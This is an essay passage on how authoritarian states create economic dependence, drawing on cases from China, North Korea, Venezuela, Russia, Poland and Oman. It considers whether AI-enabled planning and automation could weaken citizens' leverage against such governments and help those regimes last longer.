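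Governments can also create dependence by giving things away. Albertus, Fenner and Slater (2018) argue in *Coercive Distribution* that authoritarian regimes hand out benefits to weaken rival elites and make ordinary people depend on the state. They consider this one of the most effective forms of coercion. *Political Control*, a research review by Hassan, Mattingly and Nugent (2022), gives the example of governments that distribute land to peasants but withhold the legal title. A farmer who has no title to defend in court has to stay on good terms with local officials to avoid eviction. A state that can seize and redistribute land could probably issue titles as well, so withholding them looks deliberate. But land reform can also win real gratitude, and it is hard to tell whether a farmer supports the government out of gratitude or fear.

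To threaten people individually, a state also has to know who they are and where they live. *State Power and Staying Power* (Slater and Fenner, 2011) lists registering citizens and cultivating dependence among the main ways authoritarian regimes use the state to survive.

### The Chinese work unit

From the 1950s to the 1990s, most employees in Chinese cities belonged to a work unit, or *danwei*, such as a factory, school or hospital. Walder described the system in *Communist Neo-Traditionalism* (1986), based partly on interviews in Hong Kong with people who had worked in mainland factories. A large state factory provided its workers with wages, pensions, housing, medical care and childcare. Won adds in *What Comes Next After Socialism in China?* (2012) that workers needed permission to change jobs or move to another region, and that the factory kept a file on each of them. Workers also needed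 a letter from the unit to get married.

A 1986 survey in the industrial city of Tianjin shows how few alternatives people had. *Property Rights and Stratification in Socialist Redistributive Economies* (Walder, 1992) reports that 77 percent of respondents lived in housing provided by their workplace or the city, and that families spent an average of 1.6 percent of their income on rent. Of those who had worked for 31 to 35 years, 45 percent had never changed jobs, more than five times the share in Detroit.

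State factories hardly ever fired anyone. Workers who did their jobs badly got political education, and those who committed serious political offences could be sent to a labour camp. Most discipline came from milder decisions, such as who got the next flat, a promotion or a transfer to join a spouse in another city. If two workers were waiting for one flat, the one who had criticized the party secretary might wait another five years. Walder found that workers responded by deferring to their superiors, cultivating personal ties with them and seldom complaining openly.

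The work unit could also bring protesters together. In May 1989 huge numbers of Beijing employees, many under their own units' banners, marched in support of the students. After the army crushed the protests, the units made employees account for what they had done.

Markets weakened the system by giving people other ways to earn a living. Walder argues that they also gave officials less reason to enforce the party's rules, once those officials could make money elsewhere. In the 1990s state firms laid off tens of millions of workers and sold many of their flats to the tenants. The unemployed workers Won interviewed had escaped the factory's control but lost the security it gave them, and they felt betrayed.

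### Rations and family records in North Korea

North Korea's government controlled people by controlling their grain. It banned private grain trading in the 1950s and supplied townspeople through rations. The official ration was about 700 grams of grain a day for an ordinary worker and about 900 for a miner. Workplaces gave out the ration coupons and deducted days that a worker had missed. Travellers needed a permit, as well as special coupons to eat away from home. Someone who left his job or town without permission therefore had no lawful way to get enough food.

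The state also classified families by their political past under a system called *songbun*. In the 1960s officials investigated what people's ancestors had done under Japanese rule and during the Korean War, then sorted families into "core", "wavering" and "hostile" classes. A landlord's grandson could be a model worker and still count as hostile. Class affected who could enter a good university, join the party or live in Pyongyang, where rations were better. Many people from hostile families ended up working in mines and on farms.

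Hereditary classes give parents more to lose from dissent, since one person's offence can ruin a whole family's prospects. But families at the bottom have little reason to be loyal, because good behaviour rarely improves their record. Rations avoid this problem because a worker who returns to his post can get his coupons back.

The ration system broke down in the famine of the 1990s, and trade became more important than *songbun* for many families' survival. Some workers paid their factories to mark them present while they worked in the market. Kim Jong Un's recent grain monopoly may therefore restore some of the state's old control over people as well as bring in money.

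### What signing a petition cost in Venezuela

The best measurement of how much people lose by opposing a government they depend on comes from Venezuela. In 2002 and 2003, opponents of President Hugo Chávez organized three petitions for a vote on removing him, and more than 4.7 million people signed at least one. A legislator who supported Chávez published the signers' names online. A billboard in Caracas read, "Your vote is secret, your signature is not."

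Chávez won the recall vote in August 2004. Government offices then received a computer program called Maisanta, which listed everyone who had signed the third petition. An official could enter a person's identity card number to see whether she had signed and whether she took part in certain social programmes.

Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, matched the petition lists to national household surveys. They used birth dates, sex and neighbourhoods to match people, which gave them a sample of about 146,000 (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009, a working-paper version). Before the petitions, signers had earned almost 10 percent more than other people, partly because they were older and better educated. The researchers therefore looked at how the pay gap changed after officials got the list.

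Suppose, for illustration, that signers earned 110 before the list and non-signers earned 100. If non-signers' pay then rose to 120, the same 20 percent rise would have brought signers' pay to 132. If it rose only to about 125, being on the list cost signers about 5 percent of their pay.

The earnings gap between signers and non-signers had been steady from 1997 to 2004, but in the next two years signers' earnings fell by 5 percent relative to non-signers'. Their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points, or 1.5 in the working paper. They became about a tenth less likely to work for the state and more likely to do informal work, which usually paid worse.

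Signers of the third petition lost about 9 percent, while people who had signed only the first two, and so were not marked as signers in Maisanta, lost nothing. Non-signers with the same education as signers, or in the same industries, did not suffer a similar loss. They would probably have done so if the cause were Chávez's policies toward educated people or those industries. This strongly suggests that officials used the program, though its use may not explain the whole loss. By one of the estimates, signers of the third petition had already lost about 3 percent in 2003 and 2004. Their names were online by then, and the government had also fired about 18,000 oil workers after a national strike.

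An average loss of 5 percent could mean that one signer in ten lost half her income while the others lost nothing. Only 17 percent of Venezuelan workers had state jobs before the petitions, and a government that employed everyone could have taken much more from each signer.

The punishment also reduced the country's output, because it moved people into jobs that suited them less. Hsieh and colleagues estimate the loss at roughly 3 percent of national output, assuming employers lost as much from the bad matches as workers did. Better planning would not recover that output if officials kept turning away the best candidates for political reasons.

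The study does not show that the punishment reduced opposition. Chávez narrowly lost a referendum on a new constitution in 2007, and the opposition won a large majority in parliament in 2015.

### Food boxes and the fatherland card

By 2015 the price of oil had collapsed and food was scarce. The next year the government of Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, began selling cheap boxes of rice, pasta, flour and cooking oil through neighbourhood committees known as CLAPs, in which ruling-party activists had a leading role. As inflation made wages nearly worthless, a box came to be worth more than a month's minimum wage.

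In 2017 the government introduced the "fatherland card", an identity card with a code that officials could scan. People used it to claim cash bonuses and, in many places, the food boxes. During the May 2018 presidential election, party activists set up stands near polling stations and scanned the cards of people who had voted.

Scans could reveal who had stayed at home, which mattered because the main opposition parties were calling for a boycott. They could not reveal how anyone had voted, though a hungry family might not want to rely on that. Despite the pressure to vote, official turnout was only 46 percent.

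The opposition competed in Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, and tally sheets its observers collected showed Maduro losing by about two to one. Nearly eight million Venezuelans had left the country by then, and many sent money home, so their relatives depended less on government food boxes. Control of food had not given Maduro control of a secret ballot, so he declared victory despite the tallies and resorted to arresting about 2,000 people.

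### Employers who bring in votes

A government can also use jobs that it does not control directly. In 2014 Timothy Frye, Ora John Reuter and David Szakonyi published a study of Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, based on surveys of employers and workers. Just under a quarter of employers had tried to influence their workers' political behaviour, for instance by urging them to vote. This was most common in firms that depended on state money or could not easily move their assets, such as mines. Employers were also more likely to target workers who depended heavily on them.

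In a later paper, Reuter, Frye and Szakonyi argue that employers are probably better at delivering votes than party activists. An employer sees his workers every day and decides what they earn, while an activist may hardly know them. But pressure at work can also lose votes. *Vote Mobilization at Work* finds that it brings Russian workers to the polls but reduces support among the wider public, who mostly disapprove. Such pressure is less common where the media are free enough to expose it.

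This kind of pressure helped Russia's rulers come to dominate elections between 2000 and 2004. *Electoral Mobilization and Authoritarian Elections* concludes that mobilizing groups who depended on the state was a key part of how they did so. Politicians outside dictatorships use such pressure too. Hassan and colleagues describe research on a small Hungarian town whose mayor threatened to remove people from a public works scheme if they did not support his candidate. Hungary had a market economy, but people who could not find other work still had little protection from the threat.

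### When every complaint is against the state

If the state is the only employer and the only retailer, it also gets the blame for every pay cut and price rise. On 1 June 1962 the Soviet government raised the price of meat by about 30 percent and butter by about 25 percent. The locomotive works in Novocherkassk, in southern Russia, had recently cut its workers' piece rates. In a market economy the workers might have blamed their employer for the pay cut and the butcher for the price of meat, but in Novocherkassk the state was responsible for both.

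The workers went on strike that day and blocked the railway, and somebody wrote "Khrushchev for meat" on a locomotive. The next day thousands marched to the party's offices in the city centre. Troops fired on them and killed at least 24 people. The authorities later executed seven people, imprisoned about a hundred and kept the killings secret for more than 25 years. But they feared another Novocherkassk, so they left meat prices in state shops almost unchanged until 1991, even though the state was the only seller and farming became steadily more expensive.

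Polish leaders raised food prices in 1970 and 1976 and cancelled the increases both times after strikes and riots. In July 1980 they raised meat prices again, and strikes began to spread. The following month the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk dismissed Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator who had helped organize an illegal trade union, five months before she was due to retire. The yard's workers, about 17,000 people, went on strike to demand her job back and higher pay.

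Within days, strikers from hundreds of workplaces were jointly demanding a union independent of the party. The government gave in on 31 August, and the new union, Solidarity, soon had about ten million members. In *What Was Socialism, and What Comes Next*, the anthropologist Katherine Verdery links the crumbling of party rule to how socialist states organized production and its effect on consumption. Poland is a good example, since a dispute over meat and a crane operator's job became a challenge to the whole regime.

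Polish workers depended less on the state than Soviet workers did. Private farmers held most of the land, and the Catholic Church had its own buildings and money. After the 1976 protests, intellectuals formed the Workers' Defence Committee to raise money for people who lost their jobs. The government imposed martial law in December 1981, dismissed many activists and made other employees choose between the Solidarity union and their jobs. Solidarity survived underground, partly with money from the Church and from abroad.

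The state could dismiss one crane operator, but it could not dismiss 17,000 shipbuilders and still have ships. Labour-replacing AI would weaken that protection.

### What better data and AI would add

Venezuela's Maisanta database identified opponents of Hugo Chávez by their signatures on recall petitions, so it did not need AI. AI could search messages, purchases and friendships for signs of opposition among people who had never signed a petition. If the same system also ran the economy, it could stop a suspect's wages or block their food card within seconds, without waiting for an employer or official to act.

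Better detection would let a government use smaller penalties. Suppose a clerk will attend an opposition meeting unless she expects to lose more than $50 by going. If officials identify one participant in twenty, the penalty for those caught has to exceed $1,000. If software identifies half of them, a little over $100 is enough. The state could take that much by withholding a bonus, which is less likely to start a strike than dismissing a popular employee.

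Penalizing the wrong people would still create enemies. Suppose a city of a million people has 1,000 activists, and the software flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. Penalizing everyone it flags would affect 900 activists and 9,990 other people. The threat would deter activism, because activists would be ninety times as likely to be penalized as anyone else, but most of the people left with a grievance would have done nothing.

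Hassan and colleagues report Jennifer Pan's finding that the Chinese government uses its main poverty benefit, *dibao*, to identify likely protesters and head off their protests. But places with many recipients had more protest overall, apparently because people resented not getting the benefit.

Digital penalties can work quickly, as a 2022 case in China shows. Several rural banks in Henan province had frozen customers' savings, and some customers planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. In June, officials there turned the covid health codes of 1,317 depositors red, which barred them from trains and public buildings although they were not infected. The city disciplined five officials in response to public anger.

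In both cases officials chose the targets, and there is little public evidence so far of a government letting AI decide whose job, home or food to take away. The depositors kept their jobs and could still buy food. A government that ran every employer and shop could have cut off their wages and groceries with the same command that turned their codes red.

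## Is China returning to planning as AI improves?

China is well placed to try planning with AI. It has some of the world's best AI companies, a ruling party that faces no real elections, and long experience of central planning. Chinese entrepreneurs and economists have discussed a return to planning for ten years.

### The debate since 2016

In November 2016 Jack Ma, then chairman of Alibaba, told an audience in Shanghai that the planned economy would grow over the next thirty years. He said that with enough data, people might find the market's invisible hand. The next year he explained that he did not mean Soviet-style planning. Zhang Weiying, a free-market economist at Peking University, replied that data describe the past, while an entrepreneur has to judge whether people will want something that does not exist yet.

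Feng Xiang, a legal scholar at Tsinghua University, went further in a 2018 article for the Washington Post. He feared that privately owned AI would put huge numbers of people out of work and enrich a few owners of data, so he wanted society to own AI. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote his claim that AI presents "for the first time, a real alternative to the market signals" that economies have relied on. But the case for public ownership does not depend on this claim, since a state can own companies without planning the economy.

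In August 2026, Vesti.ru's *ИИ-коммунизм* ("AI Communism"), a Russian summary of an article in The Economist, reported that Chinese economists, some with links to state planning, see AI as a cure for the shortages of the Soviet system. Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, could not work out what people wanted to buy. In the summary's example, the planners of 1981–85 ordered tinned seaweed in bulk, and shops stacked it in pyramids because hardly anyone wanted it. The summary names none of the Chinese economists, so it is poor evidence of how many hold this view or whether anyone in power listens to them.

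Some Chinese Marxists hope for abundance more than for better planning. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister who holds a post at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes their reasoning in *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, published in Pearls and Irritations. In Marxist theory, only human labour creates value, and a machine just passes on the value of the labour that built it. If robots grow the cotton, sew the shirt and build more robots, the labour in a shirt and the shirt's price both fall towards zero. Private investors would stop automating once profits disappeared, but the Chinese state could keep automating and distribute the goods according to need.

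Varoufakis asks whether an elite might keep the gains instead. Chinese economists have discussed sharing them by taxing AI companies or paying everyone a basic income, but Xi Jinping, China's leader, has opposed large welfare programmes, according to *AI kan hota Kinas kommunistparti* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish summary of another Economist article.

Other Chinese economists think AI makes markets more necessary. Chen Yuyu of Peking University argues in *价格理论的复归* (陈, 2026), or "The Return of Price Theory", that AI lowers the cost of inventing and testing products. An economy could then make far more kinds of things, and it would be harder to tell which are worth making. If AI designed a thousand new kinds of tutoring, in his view no central algorithm could predict which would succeed, so companies would have to offer them for sale and see which make a profit.

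In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (2025), Heng-fu Zou of the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing accepts more of the case for planning. Zou agrees that AI strengthens planning inside firms, online platforms and government departments, but argues that planning a whole economy would still face the old problem of incentives, and that somebody would have to decide what the AI should maximize.

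These are mostly Hayek's arguments, and economists at state universities can publish them. That suggests the party has not made planning by AI its official doctrine. Even economists who praise the state's role don't propose abolishing markets. Zhou Wen and Yang Zhengyuan, of Fudan's institute of Marxism, credit China's progress in AI to a "new whole-nation system" that combines government and market. Their article on AI and productivity, *人工智能赋能新质生产力* (周 and 杨, 2025), recommends more open-source development and a market for data.

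### How the state controls private companies

The state soon used the power it already had over Ma's own companies. In October 2020 he criticized China's financial regulators in a speech, and days later they halted a share sale that was about to raise some $34 billion for his payments company, Ant Group. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion. That summer the government investigated the taxi-hailing company Didi days after it sold shares in New York, and banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

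Some of these measures had ordinary reasons. Ant arranged an enormous volume of consumer loans while banks carried nearly all the risk, and Alibaba had pressed merchants not to sell on rival sites. Regulators in other countries might have acted too, but they would probably not have stopped Ant's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Other entrepreneurs learned from the timing to keep quiet.

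The state has also taken small shareholdings that carry special rights. In 2021 an investor backed by China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of the ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and got one of the three seats on its board. A shareholder with 1 percent would ordinarily have almost no influence. In 2023 a state fund took a similar stake in a subsidiary of Alibaba. A board seat lets an official hear about decisions early and object before the company acts.

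Party rules call for a branch in any company where at least three party members work, and company law obliges firms to accommodate it. By the party's count, about 1.9 million non-state companies had party organizations at the end of 2017. In September 2020 the party leadership called for more party work in companies and for a core of businesspeople it could rely on at critical moments. Many of these branches may do little more than hold study sessions, but they would still give the party a way to pass on instructions and find out who ignores them.

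Officials also exert influence through funding. The national fund for the chip industry raised 344 billion yuan for its third phase in 2024, and a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI followed in early 2025. According to APARC's *The Economist Quotes Jean Oi on China's Economic Paradox*, The Economist found local governments building investment vehicles out of tax revenue and the capital of local state companies, and opening "AI parks" with tax breaks for promising firms.

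Investment of this kind can work against a central plan. Suppose ten cities each back a robot maker that builds a factory large enough to supply a fifth of the market. Together the factories can make twice as many robots as the market will buy. A central planner would have noticed the excess capacity, but might also have cancelled the factory that would have made the best robot. In *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) blame China's economic governance for a vicious cycle of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices. On this account, the state strongly influences investment but fails to coordinate it.

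### Support for private business

The government has meanwhile tried to reassure private owners. In July 2023, with more than a fifth of young people in cities unemployed, it published 31 measures to help private firms. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. A law to promote the private economy took effect that May. It promises private companies fair access to markets and forbids officials from imposing fines without a legal basis. But it also places the promotion of the private economy under the party's leadership, and the party controls the courts that would enforce the law's promises. Olson saw the same weakness in any ruler's promise to owners.

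Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) explains why the party might want both control and private business. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a "king's dilemma": tight control holds back innovation and growth, but a ruler who relaxes it may lose his throne. In this account, China's leaders avoided both outcomes by adapting their methods of control.

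Officials often say that private firms produce more than 60 percent of China's output and provide more than 80 percent of urban jobs. They were already using these round numbers in 2018, so the numbers can't show whether the private share has changed since. Other figures point in different directions:

- Private investors' share of fixed investment, such as buildings and machinery, fell from 64 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2024, according to official statistics.
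- Among China's 100 most valuable listed companies, the private share of total value fell from more than half in mid-2021 to about a third in mid-2024, by the count of the Peterson Institute, an American research organization.
- Private firms' share of foreign trade rose from 43 percent in 2019 to 55 percent in 2024, according to Chinese customs.

Much of the fall in private investment came from the collapse of the property market, where most of the big developers were private, rather than from a state takeover. Outside property, private investment grew by about 6 percent in 2024. The second figure is based on share prices, which reflect what investors expect, so it partly shows how badly the campaign against technology companies frightened them. Private exporters gained partly at the expense of foreign firms in China. Private firms all but disappeared from Soviet industry in the 1930s, whereas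 private owners in China still run most businesses, though with a somewhat smaller role and a good deal less independence than before.

### What is in a five-year plan?

China still publishes five-year plans, and the fifteenth, which appeared in March 2026, runs to 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* describes it as a central guide for policy, with targets for technology and some of the tools the government is likely to use to reach them. It is the first since systems like ChatGPT became popular. Since 2006 the Chinese title has used a word closer to "guideline" instead of the old word for "plan". Unlike a Soviet steel mill, which was given its quota and customers by the plan, a Chinese steel mill today finds its own customers, even if it owes money to a state bank and has a party secretary.

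Some of China's AI targets sound like quotas. In August 2025 the government said smart devices and AI agents should reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027. Stenlund reports that the authorities have urged local governments and state companies to put thousands of robots to practical use before the end of 2026. But a central planner would also have to decide which factories supply the motors and which other products go without them. The authorities left those decisions to the companies that make and buy the robots.

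They have also given conflicting instructions. In October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to "exercise prudence" in deploying AI in labour-intensive industries. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson 2026) describes this as the first time a body of this rank has called so clearly for a slowdown, though policy still strongly favours spreading AI. An official in a textile town now has to choose between meeting a robot target and keeping seamstresses in work. With youth unemployment at around 15 percent, the State Council evidently feared unrest or hardship enough to accept slower automation in some places.

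Party newspapers use grander language. People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) describes a new form of economy, driven mainly by AI, that includes production, distribution and application. Its examples are a robot inspecting a substation, driverless trucks in mines and a language model that developers abroad want to use, all of which an ordinary market economy could have.

The terms "infrastructural statecraft" and "managed pluralism", from Yu (2026), *China's Approach to AI*, may describe the political pattern better. They suit a system in which the state supplies electricity, finance and permits and lets many companies compete under its supervision. Japan and South Korea also practised this kind of industrial policy, but postwar Japan did not have the same degree of political control over owners. China's use of permits and favours resembles Hitler's way of directing private firms,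 but its government leaves companies far more freedom over what they make and charge.

### A new class of loyal owners

José Kaire sees a political purpose in how Xi treats AI companies. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body created in 2023 and led by one of Xi's closest allies, now oversees the sector. The state promotes AI firms that fit Xi's priorities and disciplines entrepreneurs who are more independent. Kaire suggests that owners who succeed through state promotion could become an alternative base of support, which would strengthen Xi's position against established elites. He adds that the extent of this is not yet known.

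Xi had already removed many rivals through his campaign against corruption, so he may not need the new owners much. They command no troops, so they could do little to protect him in a coup. But they could supply money, technology and jobs for the relatives of officials he wants to keep loyal, and an owner whose company needs a permit for its chips has good reason to do so.

Entrepreneurs who depend on the state are not always loyal to it. In 1984 the engineer Wan Runnan and others founded Stone, China's first private computer company, which grew quickly by selling to ministries and large state firms (Bequelin 2026, *Shooting the Suns*). Five years later Wan supported the protesters in Beijing, and he fled abroad after the army crushed them. His case gave the party an obvious reason to watch rich engineers. Bequelin observes that people's personal freedoms have grown with the private economy,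 but that the party has consistently blocked independent organizing.

AI may also make favoured suppliers less dominant than they look. In Chen's example, AI companies earn $2 trillion a year. If AI makes up 10 percent of the cost of the products that use it, those products are worth about $20 trillion. Xi could control every AI company and still own or direct only a small part of such an economy. He could not easily threaten other businesses by cutting off their AI, because Chinese companies have released many open models.

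### Did AI cause the tightening?

The dates count against the idea that improvements in AI are leading China back to planning. The authorities stopped Ant's share sale two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the party had been building branches in private firms long before that. The science commission was set up a few months after ChatGPT's release, but it oversees all of science and technology, and the United States had restricted advanced chip sales to China the previous October. A speaker at a Chatham House discussion called Chinese economic policy a subset of geopolitics, saying that Xi favours manufacturing, exports and innovation because of how he sees foreign threats. On that view, he would be subsidizing some strategic industry even if AI had never improved.

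AI has probably affected which companies the state watches most closely. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Beijing was consulting companies about how to stop the West from acquiring advanced technologies and star start-ups, according to a list of articles from the Hoover Institution. A government might do this for any industry it considers vital to defence, and the United States also restricts foreign purchases of such companies. Still, founders of Chinese AI companies may find it harder to sell their companies and leave, which would make them easier to control.

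If better planning software were the cause of a return to planning in China, the state would probably have started where companies already have the most data. Alibaba and its rivals have records of what hundreds of millions of people buy and how long parcels take to reach them. The government could have taken over their warehouses and begun assigning goods to households, but instead it fined Alibaba and left the shopping sites to compete.

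The retreat from the campaign may reveal more about Xi's incentives than the campaign itself. Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars of market value after 2020, growth slowed and graduates struggled to find work. From 2022 officials began to promise an end to the crackdown, and by 2025 Xi had met Ma again. The timing fits the view that lost output restrains Xi, at least in how hard he presses private firms, although he may have relented because the owners had become obedient and the state had its board seats. If AI had been able to run those firms as well as their founders, he would have had less reason to invite the founders back.

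## What leverage would citizens keep, and would such regimes last longer?

Xi Jinping may have made peace with China's technology founders because he still needed people who could run their companies. Ordinary citizens also do better when a government needs them. Their leverage is their ability to win concessions by withholding things such as labour, taxes, votes or obedience, or by threatening to do so. AI could reduce this leverage in two ways, which forecasters often treat as one. A state that used an AI planner to take over the economy could cut off any citizen's livelihood. Citizens would also stop being indispensable if AI did most of the work, whoever owned the firms.

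A bus driver could suffer one of these losses without the other. If the state owns every bus company but still needs drivers, she cannot look for another employer, but she and her colleagues can stop the buses by striking. If private companies run driverless buses, she has no work to withhold, but she may have savings or shares that no official controls. The table shows what citizens can withhold in each case.

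| | The economy needs people's labour | AI does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Many owners control the economy** | Labour, taxes, military service and money for the opposition. A dismissed critic can look for another employer. | Taxes and investment, for people who own property. Others have only votes, protest and disobedience. |
| **The state controls the economy** | Labour, if enough people strike together. The state can cut off anyone who acts alone. | Votes, if the government counts them honestly, and protest and disobedience. The state can cut off anyone. |

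An AI planner would move a country to state control of the economy, while labour-replacing AI would remove the state's need for workers. Communist Poland had state control but needed workers, so Solidarity could win concessions by stopping work at the shipyards. Better planning alone would not have taken that power away from workers.

Suppose a miners' strike would cost the state $100 million in lost coal, and the pay rise they want would cost $20 million. The state would lose less by giving in. If machines could produce 90 percent of the coal during a strike, the strike would cost only $10 million, and the state would lose less by refusing. But some workers might gain leverage. If a few hundred mechanics could stop all the machines, they could demand far more than the miners did.

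### When a state no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their people partly because they need workers to tax, soldiers to fight, and officials and police to carry out orders. This need gave even dictators a reason to build schools, and the paper counts it among the causes of democracy in South Korea and Taiwan. But a government could tax AI companies instead of wages and use machines as police and soldiers. Fewer people would then be able to refuse an order to shoot. As in Carvalho's scenario, nobody has to plot this outcome, and its early stages might bring less crime and better public services.

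Acemoglu and Robinson's well-known theory of why democracy spread raises the same worry. They argue that elites share power when they fear a revolt more than they fear what voters would do. Industrialization gave elites less reason to fear voters, because a factory is harder to divide up than a landed estate and because factory owners, unlike most landlords, profit from educated workers. It also made revolt a greater threat by bringing people together in cities and mass armies. Automation could reverse both changes. Voters who lived on state payments might demand very high taxes on the owners of the machines, and the owners could use machines to put down a revolt.

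Suppose an elite would lose 20 to higher taxes under democracy and 100 in a successful revolt. If a revolt has a 30 percent chance of success, the elite expects to lose 30 by refusing to share power, so it gives people the vote. If automation cuts that chance to 5 percent and raises the loss under democracy to 40, the elite refuses because it expects to lose only 5 by doing so.

The theory better explains why elites grant the vote than why they would later take it away. In a country that already has elections, a would-be dictator faces courts, parties and officers who may resist him. The theory also leaves out culture, and many historical cases do not fit it. But states have existed for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for only the last two hundred or so, too short a time to show that it would survive such a large economic change.

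Sharing out the profits of AI could make citizens newly dependent on the state. If a government taxes private AI companies and pays everyone $2,000 a month, it can threaten to stop a critic's payment. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would have lost their economic influence over the state, while the state would have gained economic leverage over them. Citizens would be almost as dependent as if the state owned the companies. If citizens owned shares in the companies themselves, they would be better protected, as long as courts stopped the government from confiscating the shares.

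### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Some governments already live on income that takes few workers to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. Several writers on AI expect governments that live on AI profits to neglect their people as the worst oil states do, because oil brings in the same money whether or not children there can read. They add that AI could be worse, since oil runs out and oil states still need human soldiers and clerks.

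But oil states differ widely in how well their citizens fare. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor around 1970, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money.

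Sultan Said, the first ruler of Oman to receive oil income, was no more generous. He refused to spend the money on his people and thought schools would encourage rebellion. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. His 1968 budget gave 75 percent to defence and 0.8 percent to education. By then, a rebellion in the south had become a Marxist movement that wanted to take over the whole country. In 1970, as a second group began attacks in the north, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Oman had 3 schools that year and 68 in 1973. British diplomatic records show that Qaboos saw development as a way to prevent revolution. He had defeated the rebels by 1976.

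Eibl and Hertog then tested the explanation on countries around the world. In oil-rich states where a movement seriously threatened to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the following fifteen years than in oil-rich states without such a threat. Results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements had no consistent effect, perhaps because building schools everywhere does not satisfy people who want their own country.

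Omanis therefore won schools and clinics because they were dangerous to the ruler, even though he did not need their labour. This weakens the claim that a government will neglect anyone whose work it can do without, but it offers little reassurance if AI also makes citizens less dangerous. Oman's rebels could hide in the mountains and recruit in secret, which would be much harder under constant drone surveillance. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last because cutting them would give opponents a cause, but a ruler who no longer feared opponents could cut them anyway. Omanis also did not win political power, as Qaboos kept the final say over the government throughout his almost fifty years of rule.

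Researchers disagree about whether oil helps autocrats survive. Ross (2018), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reports that most published studies find that resource wealth does some kind of harm, but that researchers disagree considerably about how. Some researchers who followed countries over long periods found no general link between oil and dictatorship. Others reply that the link appeared only after the oil nationalizations that peaked in the 1970s. If they are right, government control of oil matters even when the need for workers stays the same. The wells needed few workers before and after the takeovers, but the takeovers gave rulers the money. Norway's government also controls its oil money, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its voters can dismiss the people who manage it.

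### How autocracies end

A ruler's fall does not always end his regime. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz define a regime by the written or unwritten rules that determine which group the leaders come from and who can constrain them. Egypt's regime survived the assassination of Anwar Sadat in 1981 because Hosni Mubarak, an officer from his inner circle, replaced him. Iran's monarchy ended in 1979, when a different group, the clergy, took power. Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Fewer than half of leadership changes brought down the regime. Half of the regimes lasted 14 years or less, and the median among military and one-man regimes was eight years.

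The figures depend on what counts as a new regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, count smaller changes, so they divide the Iranian monarchy of 1925 to 1979 into several regimes where Geddes and colleagues count one. Their data cover more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, including democracies. Regimes most often ended in coups or in changes that the rulers themselves guided. They were more likely to break down in countries that were poor or had slow economic growth, and poor countries were especially prone to uprisings. These links are clearest from the First World War to the years just after the Cold War.

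Long-serving rulers face different dangers from new ones. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, studied non-monarchical autocrats who had been in power for at least twenty years at some point between 1992 and 2019. Death in office accounted for 31 percent of their exits, revolts for 24 percent and coups for only 10 percent. A ruler who has lasted that long has usually dealt with the insiders who might remove him.

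A ruler's death rarely brings down his regime. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime survived through the following year in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent after other kinds of exit (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). Even in one-man dictatorships, the survival rate after a ruler's death is about 80 percent, according to an interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023). Guinea was an exception. After President Sékou Touré died in 1984, the army seized power and dissolved his party before his colleagues could settle the succession.

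### What a working plan would change

A plan that worked as well as markets would remove one cause of breakdown, the poverty and slow growth that planning creates. If output rose from 70 to 100, people would be 43 percent richer, and shortages would set off fewer riots. But droughts and falling export prices would still cause crises, and people would still blame the state for every price rise.

The plan would do less to prevent coups. It might encourage them, because a colonel who seized power would also gain control of every firm in the country. Replacing soldiers with machines would protect the ruler more, because it would shrink the coalition he has to satisfy. A plan might help a regime win wars by supplying its army better, but it could also tempt a ruler to start them. Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia all fell to foreign armies.

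Suppose a regime has a 4 percent chance of falling each year, and slow growth and shortages account for one percentage point of that. It has an even chance of lasting 17 years. If successful central planning removes that point, the regime has an even chance of lasting 23 years. The six extra years are a real gain for the ruler, but the other three points come from coups, wars and political conflicts that planning does not solve.

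Some command economies have lasted so long that inefficiency can hardly have been their main danger. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that regimes born in violent social revolutions, such as those in the Soviet Union, China and Cuba, are unusually durable. Years of fighting gave these regimes a united leadership and a loyal army, and the regimes destroyed the landowners, churches and other groups that might have organized against them. These strengths helped several of them survive famines and economic collapse. A president who took over the economy with good software would lack this history, so his officials might be competent but have little reason to stand by him in a crisis.

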